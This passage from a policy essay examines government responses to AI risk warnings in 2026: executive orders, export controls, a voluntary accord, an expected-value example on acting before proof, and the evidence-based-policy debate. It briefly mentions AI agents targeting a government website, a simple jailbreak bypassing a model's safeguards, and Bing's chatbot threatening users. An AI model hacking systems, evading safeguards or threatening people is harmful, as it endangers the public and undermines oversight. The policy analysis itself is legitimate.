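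This is roughly what Kingdon would have expected. A plan that experts have had time to examine is usually better than one that officials devise in a hurry, but using one weakens the link between a risk claim and the measure that follows it.

Experts also disagree about how much changed. Nitansha Bansal, also at the Atlantic Council, thought the June order might mark a formal shift from innovation "at all costs" to innovation "with caution". CSIS concluded that Mythos had changed the administration's overall approach very little, and noted that most major developers were already letting CAISI test their models. The text of the order supports CSIS's view better. But the export-control order ten days later showed that officials were willing to go much further than that text suggested, so Bansal may have been right about the direction of policy.

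### Polls and the November election

Officials listened to the industry rather than the public when they weakened the June order. CSIS reported that Americans overwhelmingly wanted the federal government to regulate AI, even if that slowed innovation. If officials had followed the polls, they would have kept the longer access period, or perhaps made it mandatory.

By late September, the election explanation fits better. Trump signed the Accord 35 days before the 3 November midterm elections and 15 days after calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Eastland cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter AI guardrails. A nonbinding agreement let the president show concern without accepting the rules the industry opposed.

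The summer's hacking incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents targeted an Australian government website, had also raised public fears. Amodei had dinner with the president two days before the signing. Either the incidents or the dinner might have led to the Accord without an election. The poll may also partly reflect the incidents, so the effect of public opinion is hard to separate from that of events.

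The president's task force met the companies a month after the election to set deadlines. That suggests some interest in the substance, since a gesture meant only for voters would probably have been forgotten by December. The evidence is only partial, though, because setting dates for voluntary commitments requires very little of an administration.

A decline in attention is also hard to detect so far. Downs's cycle would predict one after the alarm of April and the arguments over cost in May and June. But new incidents kept interrupting the cycle, and by December officials were more involved with AI companies than they had been in the spring. Either the cycle is still in an early stage or new reasons for alarm keep arising.

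### Whether acting before proof is a mistake

Bessent and Powell acted before any public test existed. Whether that was an error depends on how the downsides of acting compare with the losses from waiting, which a bank can roughly estimate for itself.

Suppose a bank hears a warning like Anthropic's and thinks it has a 10% chance of being right. If it is right, acting immediately would avoid a loss of $50 million. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Acting beats doing nothing when

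p × L > C

where p is the probability that the warning is right, L is the loss that acting would avoid, and C is the cost of acting. Here p × L is $5 million. The bank is considering two measures. It could rush out software updates for $0.5 million, or take an online service offline for $4 million. Both pass.

Now suppose an independent test will arrive in a week. It confirms a correct warning 90% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Waiting for it reduces the loss the bank can avoid from $50 million to $45 million.

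The test has a 27% chance of confirming the warning (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2). If it does, the probability that the warning is right rises from 10% to 33%; if not, it falls to about 1.4%.

| | Rush out updates | Take the service offline |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0.5 million | $4 million |
| Expected gain from acting now | $4.5 million | $1 million |
| Best choice if the test confirms the warning | Act | Act |
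| Best choice if it does not | Still act | Leave the service online |
| Expected gain from waiting a week | $4 million | About $3 million |

The updates are worth having whatever the test finds, so delaying them gains the bank nothing and loses it half a million dollars. Taking the service offline also passed the simple rule, but waiting for the test result is worth three times as much, because the bank will probably find it can avoid the expense. The bank should take the service offline at once only if a week's wait would lose more than about $27 million of the $50 million.

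On this reasoning, the April bank meeting was sensible, because it took little effort and the advice would have been the same after AISI's test. The British ministers waited for the test, but their advice didn't depend on it, so they could have written a week earlier. However, a letter that cites a government test may persuade more people.

The export-control order resembles taking the service offline. The most useful test would have compared Fable 5, with its safeguards bypassed, against models already on sale. Officials could have asked for that comparison before acting, and Anthropic later published a limited version of it. They had reason to hurry because the public could already use the model and the jailbreak was fairly simple. But a restriction that expired after a week unless a test supported it would have addressed that concern and harmed customers less than an order with no end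 date.

The formula has weaknesses that matter more for governments than for banks. A bank pays for its own precautions, while officials who restrict a model impose most of the cost on its developer and customers. Because people will blame the officials if a disaster follows, they have a reason to act too readily on a frightening claim. The formula can also justify almost any precaution if the claimed loss is large enough. At a probability of one in a thousand, a claimed loss of $1 trillion would justify spending nearly $1 billion. Yet nobody can reliably tell one in a thousand from one in a million for an event that has never happened. Independent evidence about the probability is therefore most valuable when the claimed loss is largest.

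### The argument over evidence-based policy

Researchers were debating how much evidence governments need well before Mythos. In a 2024 essay, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policymakers pursuing "highly committal policy" should hold the risks to "a high evidentiary standard". The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to wait until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton, argued that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are meaningless because no past data exist to check them against.

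The fullest reply came from Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accept that evidence is indispensable but argue that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study the harms that are easier to measure. A good record can also mislead. Before the Challenger disaster, nine successful launches helped engineers to discount warnings about the tenth. The same caution applies to the argument that GPT-5.5 must be safe because nothing terrible followed its release.

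Casper and colleagues also accuse industry of using calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil-fuel companies did. They point out that five of the 2024 essay's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and founders of AI companies, had business ties that the essay did not disclose. The authors later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong. The same is true of warnings from Anthropic, which also has commercial interests.

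Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with a model, while process regulation requires them to follow certain procedures, such as registering models, assessing risks, reporting incidents or protecting whistleblowers. Lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing information. Casper and colleagues listed 15 process measures and judged that by February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom had each fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI.

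Critics might say that process rules are burdensome and lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading companies had already promised to do much of this voluntarily, and that if the information persuades a democracy to go further, that is how policy should work. The second answer is stronger, because a process can still be burdensome. The White House's framework, for example, requires participating developers to limit their own staff's access to a model for up to 30 days.

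The two sides had moved closer together by the summer of 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, supported transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. In *Science* that year, Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. The two sides still disagree, mostly about how much proof a government needs before it restricts something and whose evidence it should trust. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a large AI research conference establish what the evidence shows. Casper and colleagues would probably have reservations, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the top 20 contributors of papers to that conference in 2023.

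The events of 2026 support parts of both arguments. Casado's test of marginal risk suited the Fable 5 jailbreak, because the dispute was about how the model compared with other available models. The test would help much less with an ability that no earlier model had. Casper and colleagues were right that voluntary disclosure leaves gaps, since officials still rely on companies for information about their most capable unreleased models.

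Leicht and Phillips-Robins add a danger that neither side had emphasised. They argue that improvised decisions tend to rest on "thin evidence and political happenstance", so officials respond to what they happen to learn and miss what developers conceal. Harsh action on weak evidence could then leave governments with less evidence the next time, because a company that discovers a dangerous biological ability might hesitate to report it after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

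One remedy is to decide in advance what evidence will lead to what action. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends "if-then" triggers, under which a particular ability or pattern of incidents automatically leads to tighter access, independent review or suspension. The proposal is for public institutions that use AI, but a regulator could use the same approach. The June order contained only part of such a trigger, because it set a classified threshold for deciding which models deserve review but stated no consequence for a model that fails. The export-control order imposed a consequence without a published threshold.

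Triggers work less well when the defence takes years to build. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' warning may have been enough for companies to fix their software after Mythos, but that vaccines, disease surveillance and stocks of protective equipment take far longer. A government that waits for a positive test of a model's biological abilities before starting on these will probably be too late. Surveillance and protective equipment would also help in an ordinary pandemic, so they are worth paying for even if the warnings about AI turn out to be exaggerated.
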